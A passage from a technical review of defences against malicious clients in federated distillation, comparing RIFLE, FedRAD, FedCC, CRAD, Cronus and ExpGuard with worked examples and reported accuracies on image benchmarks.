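The right-hand side is the divergence of the teacher from the server's old prediction, which cannot be negative. The weighted average of the KL changes is therefore positive whenever the server's prediction changes, even if all ten clients are malicious. In the first example, both sides equal 0.061. If the server initially agrees with the honest clients, their KL changes are negative, so at least one attacker's must be positive, whether or not the attackers send the same predictions.

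If the server's predictions do not change, every client scores zero. Read strictly, RIFLE's rule would then flag all ten clients, even if they are honest and agree perfectly with the server.

### Comparing each client with the others

One repair is to compare each client with the aggregate of the other clients instead of the server's old position. Including the client's own prediction would pull the reference towards it. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of average for training. Each device learns from the mean output of all the other devices, which the server calculates by subtracting the device's own contribution from the total and dividing by the number of devices left. The same calculation could provide a reference for a trust score.

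The table gives each client's KL divergence from the others, using RIFLE's weights for the average, next to its KL change.

| Server before (cat, dog) | Clients | KL change | Divergence from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | Nine at 0.9, 0.1 | +0.105 | 0.014 |
| | One at 0.05, 0.95 | −0.646 | 1.994 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Nine at 0.9, 0.1 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| | One at 0.05, 0.95 | +0.251 | 1.994 |
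| 0.7, 0.3 | Six at 0.9, 0.1 | −0.034 | 0.185 |
| | Four at 0.05, 0.95 | +0.099 | 1.000 |

The new score puts the dissenters further away than the honest clients in all three examples, including the one where the server already agrees with the honest clients. A cut-off of 0.5 would separate the two groups in each. The server's old position now affects the score only through the weights, and would have no effect if the weights were equal.

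The repair does not help the client that correctly identifies the dog, because that client's divergence is also 1.994. It also depends on most clients being honest. If six of the ten clients were attackers and all ten had equal weight, each attacker would have a divergence of 0.37 from the others and each honest client would have 0.70.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, reach the same limit in a different way. They propose paying clients according to how often their answers match another client's on the same input, minus how often they match on unrelated inputs. The subtraction stops a client from earning money by always giving the same answer. If a share λ of clients swap the labels in the same way, the difference between an honest client's expected reward and a swapper's is proportional to 1 − 2λ. Honest clients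 therefore earn more only while fewer than half collude. Witt and colleagues point out that if every client called cats dogs and dogs cats, no scheme that relied on the clients' reports alone could detect it.

Their guarantee also assumes that matching answers are a sign of accuracy. They argue that this usually holds even when the clients' data differ, and they checked it on MNIST and a set of news articles with Dirichlet parameters from 0.1 to 100. However, their condition concerns agreement across a whole set of inputs, so it can hold even if nine clients out of ten are wrong about every dog.

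### Changing the threshold

Another possible fix is to keep the KL change but move the threshold away from zero. Lowering it to −0.05 would clear every majority client in the table and still catch the attacker at −0.646, but miss the attackers at +0.251 and +0.099. Raising it above +0.251 would catch them all but also flag the nine honest clients at +0.105.

A better version would compare each client's change with the median change in the round and flag large differences in either direction. Arefijamal and colleagues mention "anomalous" shifts as well as negative ones, which fits this version. The dissenters in the table differ from the median by 0.75, 0.25 and 0.13, so a limit of 0.1 would catch them all. But this version tests for unusual clients, and it would still reject the dog expert.

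The limit would also have to change during training, because the gaps shrink as the server's predictions settle. If the server starts at 0.9 and 0.1 and all the clients repeat their predictions in a second round, the server moves only from 0.870 to 0.867 in that round, and the gap between the attacker and the median falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The attacker would then pass the first round's limit without having changed its predictions.

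### Averaging over inputs

RIFLE averages the divergence over the whole public dataset, which can protect an honest client with unusual knowledge. Suppose 10% of the pictures show dogs and the dog expert agrees with the other nine clients about the cats. The server starts at 0.7 and 0.3 on every picture. The expert's KL change is +0.116 on the cats and −0.480 on the dogs, averaging +0.057, so RIFLE does not flag the expert. The average stays positive if dogs make up less than about 19% of the pictures.

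An attacker that answers honestly on 90% of the pictures and lies about the other 10% also gets +0.057. Averaging makes the rule more tolerant of any client that disagrees on only a few inputs, whether the disagreement is honest or malicious.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't prevent the reversal that occurs when the server already agrees with the honest clients. The convexity argument applies to each input separately, so it also applies to the average. If the server is still learning some inputs, the result depends on what share they make up. Suppose the attacker lies on every picture, and the server starts at 0.7 and 0.3 on the pictures it is still learning and at 0.9 and 0.1 on the rest. The attacker's average change is negative only if the server is still learning more than about 27% of the pictures. At 10%, the average change is +0.157 for the attacker and +0.007 for each honest client,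 so RIFLE flags nobody. Below about 4%, the honest clients' average change becomes negative, so RIFLE flags them and not the attacker.

This may help explain how the rule could do well in short experiments. Arefijamal and colleagues report accuracy gains within ten rounds, when the server's model may still have had a lot of room to improve, especially on CIFAR-100. A longer run would be a harder test of the rule.

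### Averaging over rounds

Averaging over several rounds is a common way to reduce noise in a trust score. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) has each client send a running average of its gradients, so random differences between honest clients partly cancel out. If an attacker pushes in the same direction every round, the push does not cancel out, and the attacker becomes easier to detect.

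However, the errors in the ten-client examples are systematic. A client with pictures of dogs will disagree with the others about dogs in every round, as consistently as an attacker would, so averaging over more rounds would only make RIFLE more likely to flag it.

Adding up KL changes has a further problem. If a client's predictions stay fixed, its divergence after one round is its divergence before the next, so the intermediate values cancel and the total is the first divergence minus the last. If the server starts in agreement with the honest clients and ends slightly closer to the attacker, the attacker's total is therefore positive, regardless of how many rounds it includes.

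In practice clients retrain, so the cancellation would not be exact. But attackers can change their behaviour too, which can make a long memory a weakness. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tests running averages with three workers over 3,000 rounds, changing which worker is malicious during training. The error stopped improving at a sub-optimal level for every memory length tested, whereas training stayed relatively stable when the same worker was malicious throughout.

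## FedRAD and prediction consensus: scoring clients whose data differ

Comparing clients with one another avoids RIFLE's dependence on the server's starting point, but an honest client with unusual data may still lose influence because its predictions differ from theirs.

*FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) is an early method of this kind. It uses the median of the clients' logits as the reference prediction. Its server needs each client's parameters, whereas Cronus is a defence for systems in which clients share only predictions.

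### Counting medians

The server runs every client's model on a set of unlabelled images. For each image and each class, it finds the client whose logit is the median and adds one to that client's count. With 10,000 images and ten classes, the counts add up to 100,000. A client's score, s_k, is its count divided by this total.

The server then adjusts the scores for the amount of data each client holds:

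w_k = n_k · s_k / Σ_j n_j · s_j

FedRAD averages the clients' parameters using these weights. It then trains the averaged model on the unlabelled images to reproduce the probabilities that the median logits give. The result is the next global model.

Here is a count for three invented clients and two pictures. Clients A and B trained mostly on cats, and client C trained on many dogs.

| Picture | Logit for | A | B | C | Median |
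|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5, from C |
| | dog | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5, from B |
| Dog | cat | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0, from B |
| | dog | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0, from B |

B has three counts and C has one, so they score 0.75 and 0.25. A has none and scores 0, although it ranks the classes exactly as B does.

The median logits for the dog picture are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", so the server trains its model to call the dog a cat. The mean logits would be 1.17 and 1.83, giving the right answer, because C's confident prediction outweighs the others in the mean. The median limits how much one client's extreme logits can change the result, which also makes it useful against attackers. Sturluson and colleagues give an example in which one of ten clients sends a logit of 1,005 instead of 5. The mean rises from 3 to 103, while the median stays at 3. The lone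 correct client from the ten-client calculation therefore loses out here too, because the median limits its influence as it would an attacker's.

The count also changes if a client adds a constant to all its logits, even though this has no effect on its predictions. If A subtracted 0.7 from all its logits, its probabilities would stay the same, but it would now supply three of the four medians, with one from B and none from C. Chance differences between clients average out over thousands of images, but a constant offset does not.

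Adjusting for data size can help an expert with a lot of data. If B has 100 examples and C has 900, C's weight rises from 25% to 75%. However, the server has to accept the number each client reports, so an attacker with a low score could make up for it by claiming a large dataset.

### Tests with 30 clients

Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST with a small neural network, 30 clients and 30 rounds of training, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Some attackers added random noise with a variance of 20 to every parameter. Others changed all their labels to 0 before training, a simple form of label flipping. The table gives the test error (%) for the most skewed data (α = 0.1).

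| Method | No attackers | 10 noisy clients | 10 label flippers | 5 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of parameters | 9.1 | 90.1 | 38.1 | 89.6 |
| Median of each parameter | 81.2 | 69.2 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| FedDF (distils from mean logits) | 9.2 | 89.7 | 61.5 | 90.0 |
| Distillation from median logits, no scores | 9.2 | 90.1 | 16.7 | 90.2 |
| FedRAD | 9.4 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| FedRAD on random noise | 9.7 | 13.1 | 59.5 | 12.8 |

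With ten label flippers, FedRAD's error was 13.1%, compared with 38.1% for plain averaging, whose error had a standard deviation of 28 points between seeds. Taking the median of each parameter gave an error of 90.1%, but this is a less fair baseline because its error was already 81.2% with no attackers.

Most of the protection against label flipping came from the median logits. Distilling from them without the scores gave an error of 16.7%. Adding the scores lowered the error by less than four percentage points, and the two methods' results overlap given the variation between seeds.

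Against noisy clients, the scores reduced the error from 90.1%, about the same as guessing, to 12.6%. Training without them probably failed because distillation starts from the average of the clients' parameters. If ten of 30 equally weighted clients add noise with a variance of 20, the noise in each averaged parameter has a standard deviation of √(10 × 20) / 30, or about 0.47. That is many times the size of a typical weight in such a network, and distillation apparently could not repair the damage. With scoring, a noisy model gets almost no weight in the average, because its logits are so extreme that they are hardly ever the median and its score is therefore close to zero.

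FedRAD also fails when too many clients are faulty. With ten noisy clients, ten label flippers and only ten honest clients, its error was about 60% even when the honest clients had similar data, though no other method in that test learned anything.

The evaluation used MNIST, an easy dataset, and did not test backdoors or adaptive attackers. Sturluson and colleagues do not explain where the server's 10,000 unlabelled images come from. MNIST's test set contains 10,000 images, and if the server used those, the reported errors would be measured on images it had already used, without their labels, to train the model.

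### Random noise instead of images

A server may have no suitable images, so Sturluson and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces them with random noise for both scoring and distillation. It performed almost as well as the original against noisy clients, with an error of 13.1% compared with 12.6%. This makes sense because a model with badly damaged parameters gives extreme logits on almost any input.

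The variant failed against label flippers. At α = 0.1 its error was 59.5%, and when clients had similar data it was 90.2% with every seed. MNIST's test set contains 980 zeros among its 10,000 images, so 90.2% is exactly the error of a model that always predicts "0", which is what the attackers wanted. Plain averaging had an error of 17.3% in the same test, so using random noise was much worse than having no defence.

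A model trained to classify everything as 0 differs from an honest client's model mainly in its predictions on digits. Random noise contains no digits, so a server using it is unlikely to detect the difference or correct it by distillation.

### What the tests show about honest clients

Without attackers, FedRAD's error at α = 0.1 was only 0.3 points higher than that of plain averaging, which is encouraging for honest clients with unusual data. Never recognising one of the ten digits would raise a model's error by about ten points, so FedRAD cannot have completely failed to learn a digit that plain averaging learned.

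This is surprising at first, because few clients had many examples of any one digit. Sturluson and colleagues divided each digit among the 30 clients using a Dirichlet distribution. With α = 0.1, the chance that two images of the same digit belong to the same client is (0.1 + 1) / (30 × 0.1 + 1), or 27.5%, about the same as if three or four clients shared the digit equally. The median logit for a 7 must therefore often come from a client with almost no 7s in its training data.

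The design of the test may explain why this did so little harm. Every client starts the round from the shared global model, so a client without any 7s can still recognise them to some extent. Each digit is also scarce at most clients, so no digit has an advantage. The dog expert is worse off because the other clients have all trained on cats and none on dogs. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of all ten digits, so the experiments never tested one expert against a majority of clients that all lacked the same class.

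With ten label flippers, FedRAD's error was 3.7 points higher than with no attackers. Sturluson and colleagues do not report errors for each digit, so the increase could be spread evenly over the digits or concentrated in one, where it would amount to more than a third of that digit's images.

The only evidence about individual clients is a set of bar charts showing how often each one supplied the median. According to Sturluson and colleagues, label flippers did so less often than honest clients on average, even with skewed data. But an individual honest client could still have a very low score. The client most at risk in this test would be one whose data are mostly zeros, because its model would closely resemble the attackers' models.

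The evidence that blocking clients can do harm is clearer. Sturluson and colleagues also tested AFA and FedMGDA+, which compare clients' parameters and permanently block clients whose scores stay low. Both blocked some honest clients when there were no attackers and the data were highly skewed. AFA had an error of 10.4%, and their version of FedMGDA+ had an error of 21.1%. FedRAD never blocks a client permanently, so a client with a low score in one round can recover in the next.

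### Trust weights in prediction consensus

FedRAD gives each client a single score. In a system without a server, each client can instead decide how much to trust every other client. In the method proposed in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023), clients share their predictions on a common set of unlabelled inputs, and each client compares the others' predictions with its own.

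Client i calculates its trust in client j from

γ_ij = (1/N) Σ_x cos( P_i(x), P_j(x) ) / H( P_i(x) )

w_ij = γ_ij / Σ_k γ_ik

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two clients' probabilities are the same and falls towards 0 as their probabilities concentrate on different classes. H is the entropy, −Σ P(y) · ln P(y), which is low when a prediction is confident. Dividing by client i's entropy therefore gives more weight to agreement on inputs it classifies confidently.

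Client i then labels each shared input with the weighted average of all clients' predictions, Σ_j w_ij · P_j(x). It trains on these labels and its own labelled data together, and the process repeats. A server with its own model could use the same formula, with itself as client i.

Whether this protects an expert depends on how the other clients behave when they don't know the answer. For example, a client might never have seen a dog, while half the pictures in the shared set show cats and half show dogs. For cat pictures, this client gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05. An expert gives the same probabilities for cat pictures, but for dog pictures it gives "cat" 0.05 and "dog" 0.95.

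- If the client is unsure about dogs and gives them 0.6 and 0.4, its trust in the expert is 91% of its trust in a client identical to itself. Without the division by entropy, the figure would be 80%.
- If it is sure that dogs are cats and gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the figure is 55%, and dividing by entropy makes no difference.

The formula therefore works well if clients make low-confidence predictions on inputs unlike their training data. If they are confidently wrong instead, a client trained on the relevant data still has some influence, but its single vote, at about half weight, will not outweigh several confident mistakes.

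Fan and colleagues prove that the clients' predictions on the shared inputs eventually agree if all trust weights are positive, the models are flexible enough to fit both sets of labels, and the correct labels do not conflict between clients. They also prove that a single client with bad data will have the least influence on the final agreement if each of the other clients always trusts it least and it always receives the least trust in total. However, the proof uses only the trust weights, so it would apply equally to an honest expert whom everyone else trusted least.

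### Results with flipped labels

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments used ten clients whose data were mildly skewed (α = 1). In some tests, two of the clients had entirely wrong labels. Fan and colleagues also used skin images from six hospitals, where the differences between clients are real. The table compares plain averaging of predictions with trust weights that the clients update every round. For tests with bad clients, it gives the average accuracy of the other clients.

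| Dataset | Plain averaging | Trust weights | Plain averaging, with bad clients | Trust weights, with bad clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 61.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.1% | 30.8% | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| Skin images | 29.0% | 29.1% | 24.7% | 26.9% |

The trust weights improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points when some clients were bad and made little difference otherwise. Plain averaging of predictions was already fairly robust, as it was in the work on distillation and Byzantine clients.

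Fan and colleagues also show the trust weights from one round in the middle of training. The two attackers, whose labels were wrong, received less total trust than any honest client. This is more informative than FedRAD's averages, but it covers only one round with mild skew. The shared CIFAR images also contained equal numbers of every class, so a client that disagreed with the others about one class in CIFAR-10 would disagree on only a tenth of the images, which limits how much trust it could lose.

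Fan and colleagues assume that clients report their predictions honestly, so the bad clients in these tests have bad data but do not lie about their models' predictions. Each client also assigns a single weight to each of the others, so if it trusts one that is an expert on dogs, it must trust that client equally on everything else.

### FedCC: letting clients answer "unknown"

Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026) designed *FedCC* to correct the overconfident predictions themselves. They point out that models trained on skewed data tend to assign everything to their most common classes, even inputs from classes they have never seen. FedCC gives each client's model an extra "unknown" class, so that it does not have to choose one of the classes it knows.

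Each client first trains on its own labelled data. It then labels the public inputs itself, putting a share a(x) on its model's top class and the rest on "unknown":

a(x) = ( B − min(B, H(x)) ) / ( B + U )

H(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for input x. To compute B, the client runs its model on an image of a single colour. Since the image contains nothing to recognise, the prediction shows which classes the model favours by default, and B is the entropy of that prediction after slight smoothing. U is ln(m + 1), where m is the number of classes for which the client has few or no examples. The share is therefore small for a client whose data cover few classes, and it falls to zero for inputs where the model's prediction is uncertain.

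For a client whose data contain only one of the ten classes, B is about 0.009 and U is 2.3, so a(x) is never more than 0.4%. This client labels almost every public image "unknown", even those that show its own class. Training on its labelled data has the opposite effect, because it teaches the model to recognise that class. A client with five equally common classes could assign up to 47% to its top class.

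The client trains on both sets of data and sends its predictions to the server, which gives it a separate weight for every input:

w_k(x) = ( 1 − P_k(unknown | x) ) / Σ_j ( 1 − P_j(unknown | x) )

The server averages the predictions, removes "unknown" and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

This is enough for the dog expert's prediction to prevail. Suppose nine clients give a dog probabilities of 0.9 for "unknown", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", and the expert gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. The expert gets half the total weight, and the server's final probability for "dog" is 0.86.

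Ye and colleagues tested this with ten clients that each had one class of CIFAR-10. FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while none of the 15 other methods exceeded 12.7%. The final prediction combined the outputs of all ten models, using the weights above. Since each model was trained on only one class, this accuracy was possible only if the model trained on the correct class usually outweighed the other nine. This is the clearest published evidence that a method can preserve the influence of honest clients with rare knowledge. The advantage disappeared with milder skew. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, FedCC reached 74.7% and one of the other methods reached 76.6%.

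The public images in these tests were a random tenth of the training data, so they closely matched the clients' own data. An "unknown" class may be less reliable on public data from another source, because a client's model might misclassify images from the classes it was trained on.

### The cost of believing experts

Ye and colleagues did not test FedCC with attackers, and its weights depend on what clients report about their own knowledge. If one of the nine other clients in the dog example were malicious, it could give "unknown" a probability of 0 and "cat" a probability of 1. The server's final probabilities would then be 0.59 for "cat" and 0.41 for "dog", so one malicious client in ten would be enough to overrule the expert.

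The same attacker would have much less influence on a picture of a cat if the other nine clients' models recognised cats well. Each would give "unknown" a low probability and so have almost as much weight as the attacker. Rare classes are the easiest to attack because few honest clients' models give "unknown" a low probability for them.

Other methods that favour experts have the same weakness. In a method from Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, each client fits a probability distribution to the logits its model produces on labelled examples that it has held back from training. If the logits for a public input look typical of that distribution, the client probably knows the class. The weights are

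w_i(x) = p_i(x) / Σ_j p_j(x)

where p_i(x) is the probability density of client i's logits for that input.

With 20 clients that each had two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, these weights raised average accuracy from 21.7% to 39.5%. With nine classes per client, they lowered it from 75.4% to 73.2%, because they concentrated on a few clients when all of them could contribute something useful. Raising each density to the power of 0.25 before calculating the weights reduced this loss to less than half a point and lowered accuracy in the two-class test by only about one point.

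Kovalchuk and colleagues did not include attackers either. A malicious client could send the server a narrow distribution centred on the logits it planned to use. With ten classes, cutting each standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 makes the density at the centre ten billion times as high. Even after the server raises this density to the power of 0.25, the client's weight before normalisation is about 316 times as large.

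*FedProtoKD* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2025) treats a large variance among a client's logits as a sign of confidence and weights each client by that variance. An attacker could get 100 times the weight before normalisation just by multiplying its logits by ten.

FedRAD gives less weight to a client that differs from the others, even if it is right. FedCC and the method of Kovalchuk and colleagues allow a client to differ if it claims to know the subject, but they can't check the claim, so they may trust a client that is wrong. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated learning for medical diagnosis, describes the same conflict between tolerating skewed data and resisting malicious clients, but does not measure it.

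### An expert that lost its influence

An experiment to measure the conflict would need attackers, a class that only one honest client knows, and separate results for that class. None of the experiments described so far has all three. FedRAD's tests include attackers and strong skew but report only the overall error, and FedCC's tests include experts but no attackers.

The most detailed results for rare classes come from Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CRAD*, although they did not test attackers either. In CRAD, clients exchange models directly and run them on their own data. Each client also reports its accuracy on every class, measured on its own labelled validation data. The weight for client j and class c is approximately

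w = (n + 4) / ( ã · (1 − ã) )

where n is the number of validation examples of that class and ã is the client's accuracy on them, adjusted slightly towards 50%. This is the inverse of the variance of the accuracy estimate. An accuracy of 90% on 100 examples gives a weight of about 1,020, and the same accuracy on ten examples gives about 83.

The formula gives more weight to clients whose accuracy is more certain, even if that accuracy is poor. A client that is right 10% of the time gets the same weight as one that is right 90% of the time. CRAD therefore filters the clients before it applies the weights. For each class, it removes clients with too few training examples, then keeps the half or so of the rest that are closest to the consensus.

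With ten clients and α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, CRAD reached 78.6% accuracy overall, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging of predictions. The difference was much larger for the rarest class, at about 56% against 47%. When Bilbeisi and colleagues tested the filter without the weights, it was no better than plain averaging on rare classes. The improvement came mainly from the weights, which depend on labelled data, rather than from agreement between clients.

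Bilbeisi and colleagues also describe a case in which the filter made a prediction worse, for a photograph of a bird. One client had 1,798 training images of birds, far more than any other, and correctly classified 84.2% of the birds in the test set. The client gave "bird" a probability of 60.7%, while the consensus was 37.6%. The difference of 23.1 points exceeded the limit of 15.7, so CRAD removed this client. The final probability for "bird" was 24.2%, lower than the consensus before filtering.

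Bilbeisi and colleagues suggest relaxing the filter for clients with a lot of data on the class in question. That would have kept the bird expert, but an attacker could get the same treatment by falsely claiming to have 1,798 images of birds.

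## Cronus and ExpGuard: defending a system that shares only predictions

FedRAD's clients send their parameters to the server, so an attacker can damage the averaged model directly as well as through its predictions. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) had already prevented this direct attack by having clients share only predictions.

In Cronus, each client first trains alone on its private data. In every round after that, the clients send the server their predictions on a set of unlabelled public inputs. The server combines the predictions for each input and returns the result. Each client then trains on its private data and the public inputs, using the combined predictions as labels for the public inputs. Clients never replace their own models with a global one, so they can use different architectures.

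### Filtering one input at a time

An attacker who controls several clients gains most by having them all pull the average the same way. But this also spreads the predictions out along that direction, which gives the server something to look for. For each public input, the server

1. averages the clients' probabilities and calculates their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread around the average
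2. finds the direction in which they spread most (the matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue)
3. measures how far each client is from the average along that direction and removes the most distant clients
4. repeats these steps with the remaining clients, then averages their predictions.

In the earlier ten-client example, nine clients gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 and one gave 0.05. The average is 0.815, so the nine are 0.085 away from it and the tenth is 0.765 away. If the server removes the most distant client, the average returns to 0.9. The server would also remove the honest client that recognises dogs, but only on pictures of dogs, because it assesses the clients separately for each input.

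The algorithm as printed stops filtering once the largest variance is 9 or less. The variance of probabilities in any direction cannot exceed about 0.5, so the server would never remove any predictions. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues used a simpler version with two passes, each of which removes half the expected share of malicious clients. The server must therefore guess that share, and it discards about that share of the predictions even when every client is honest.

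With enough clients, the original filter provably keeps the error in the average at most proportional to σ√ε with high probability, where ε is the share of malicious clients and σ measures how much the honest predictions vary. The number of clients needed grows with the number of values each one sends. A prediction for a CIFAR-10 image has only ten values, while the model behind it has far more parameters. Chang and colleagues calculate that a system sharing parameters would need about a million times as many clients for the same guarantee.

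### Tests with older attacks

On CIFAR-10, Chang and colleagues trained 16 honest clients with 2,500 private images each and 10,000 public images. Without attackers, Cronus reached an average accuracy of 80.1%. When the researchers added 15 malicious clients, the most damaging attack they tested reduced accuracy to 78.0%. On three other datasets, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

Systems that shared parameters did much worse. A single malicious client cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.4% to 11.3%, close to guessing. Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed average of each parameter, fell from 89.0% to 75.6% with four malicious clients, the most it is designed to tolerate.

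Cronus was 8.3 points less accurate than plain averaging of parameters when every client was honest. An operator who expected only a few attackers might reasonably have preferred Bulyan.

The tests also don't show how much the filter contributes. Chang and colleagues compared Cronus with systems that share parameters, but not with a plain average of the same predictions. The attacks were either label flipping or methods designed to corrupt parameters, and nobody had yet tried to design an attack for a system that shares predictions.

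### Why probabilities limit the harm

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, by Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2025), supplies both the comparison and the attacks. The paper studies a simple system called FedDistill. The server sends its model to the clients, each client trains it on private data, and the clients return probabilities for a set of unlabelled public inputs. The server then averages these probabilities and trains a model from scratch to reproduce them, without scoring or removing any clients.

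Even so, a simple attack did little to disrupt FedDistill. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise instead of parameters. When 45% of clients all gave the same random label for each picture, FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%.

One reason is that a client can influence the server's model only through the labels the server trains on. If b is the share of malicious clients, Y_H the honest clients' average prediction and Y_B the malicious clients' average, the server trains towards

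Y = (1 − b) · Y_H + b · Y_B

although it should be training towards Y_H. The two targets differ by b · (Y_H − Y_B).

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the loss fastest. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is a linear function of the difference between the model's prediction and the target. An error in the target therefore causes a proportional error in the gradient:

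size of the gradient error ≤ C · b · ‖Y_H − Y_B‖ ≤ √2 · C · b

C depends on the model's current parameters and the public inputs, but not on what the attackers send. The √2 is the greatest possible distance between two sets of probabilities. If one client is certain of "cat" and sends (1, 0), and another is certain of "dog" and sends (0, 1), the distance between their predictions is √(1² + 1²). The error is therefore at most 0.14 · C when 10% of clients are malicious and 0.64 · C when 45% are, whereas there is no such limit when clients share parameters.

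Roux and colleagues also prove that if training settles at a point where the gradient for the corrupted target is zero, the gradient for the honest target is also small there, within the same bound.

This doesn't guarantee good accuracy. C is not estimated, and the gradient can be small at a poor solution as well as a good one. The proof also treats the honest clients' predictions as fixed, which is true only within a round. In the next round, these clients start from the server's damaged model, so their predictions may get worse.

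The bound also holds only if the server averages probabilities rather than logits, which have no upper limit. This may be why plain averaging did much worse in *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), where clients with strongly skewed data share logits. Accuracy there collapsed once more than 10–20% of clients were malicious. Converting the logits to probabilities first, as RIFLE does, avoids this problem.

Distillation does not always protect a system. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found in *HYDRA-FL* that distillation techniques meant to cope with differences between clients' data can increase the damage from model poisoning. The bound covers only systems where clients send only predictions, so it does not apply to FedRAD.

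### ExpGuard: adding up the evidence

Cronus filters the predictions for each input separately and keeps no record of earlier inputs. It may therefore miss a client whose predictions are slightly suspicious on every picture, although the pattern would be obvious across thousands of pictures. Roux and colleagues designed ExpGuard to use that pattern.

ExpGuard measures distance in the same way as Cronus, along the direction in which the predictions for an input spread most. Instead of removing clients, it adds up each client's distances over all public inputs to give an outlier score, s_i. It then updates the client's weight:

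new weight = old weight · exp(−s_i)

The server divides the weights by their total and uses them to average the predictions. In the next round it multiplies the same weights again, so a client's weight reflects every round so far.

The ten-client example shows how quickly this works. Suppose there is only one picture, all clients repeat their predictions each round, and the server measures distances from the unweighted average. Each honest client's prediction differs from the average by 0.085 for both "cat" and "dog", so its distance is 0.085 · √2 = 0.120. The attacker's distance is 0.765 · √2 = 1.082. Every client starts with a weight of 1.

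| After round | Weight of one honest client | Attacker's weight | Attacker's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.339 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.115 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.039 | 0.6% |

After three rounds, the server's probability for "cat" is 0.895, almost the 0.9 it would reach without the attacker. In this example, RIFLE would reduce the attacker's share only to between 3.6% and 5.9%, depending on where the server started. ExpGuard also avoids the reversal that affects RIFLE's KL change, because its score doesn't use the server's earlier predictions.

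The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so they are very sensitive to the scores' scale. The public set for CINIC-10 has 90,000 images. If the distances were simply summed over these images, an average difference of 0.001 per image between two clients would add up to 90. Since exp(−90) is effectively zero, the server would follow a single client. The scores need scaling if several clients are to keep some weight, so the calculations below use the average distance per image.

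A long memory has drawbacks for honest clients. Suppose the tenth client had a faulty camera, which its owner repairs after the third round. If all ten clients now agree, every distance is zero and the weights stop changing, so the repaired client's weight stays at 5.6% of each other client's for the rest of training. Under FedRAD, the same client would recover immediately.

The dog expert is also worse off than under Cronus. If 10% of the pictures show dogs and the expert agrees with everyone about the rest, its weight relative to the other clients falls by about 9% per round. After ten rounds it is down to 38% of its starting value, and the lower weight applies to its predictions on cats as well as dogs.

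ExpGuard is a multiplicative weights method. Chang and colleagues tested another such method, which scored clients by how far their parameters were from the average. An attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.2% to 14.2%, and they note that two malicious clients are enough. Parameter updates can be any size, so a malicious update can shift the average so far that the honest clients look like outliers. The same attack would not work on ExpGuard, because clients send it probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

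### Nine malicious clients out of 20

Roux and colleagues tested FedDistill with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, over ten rounds. This is a severe test because, with equal weights, nine attackers can change the top class in the averaged prediction wherever the honest clients' lead is below 9/11, or about 0.82.

Two purpose-built attacks aim to move the average as far as possible from the honest clients' predictions. The loss attack measures this distance by the server's training loss. The class attack also considers which classes resemble each other, since mistaking a dog for a car is a worse error than mistaking it for a wolf.

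ExpGuard was compared with plain averaging, Cronus's filter and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. Taking the median for each class separately would not always give valid probabilities. For three clients that send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), it gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.

The table gives the server's accuracy on CINIC-10. In the last two rows, the attackers kept their predictions within the range of the honest clients' predictions.

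| Nine of the 20 clients | Plain averaging | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, like the rest | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Loss attack | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class attack | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| Loss attack within honest range | 75.3% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Class attack within honest range | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 72.9% |

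ExpGuard lost just over one point against the class attack, while plain averaging lost 34. FedDistill's natural resistance is enough for random errors but not for a large group of attackers who coordinate well. This is probably because random labels have no pattern for the server's model to learn, whereas both of the designed attacks give similar pictures similar wrong labels.

When all clients were honest, ExpGuard did not reduce accuracy on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 86.2%, which is within the variation between runs. ExpGuard takes under a tenth of a second per round for 100,000 images in ten classes.

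Cronus's filter was equally harmless without attackers, which suggests that the 8.3 points Cronus lost in the tests by Chang and colleagues came mostly from sharing predictions instead of parameters.

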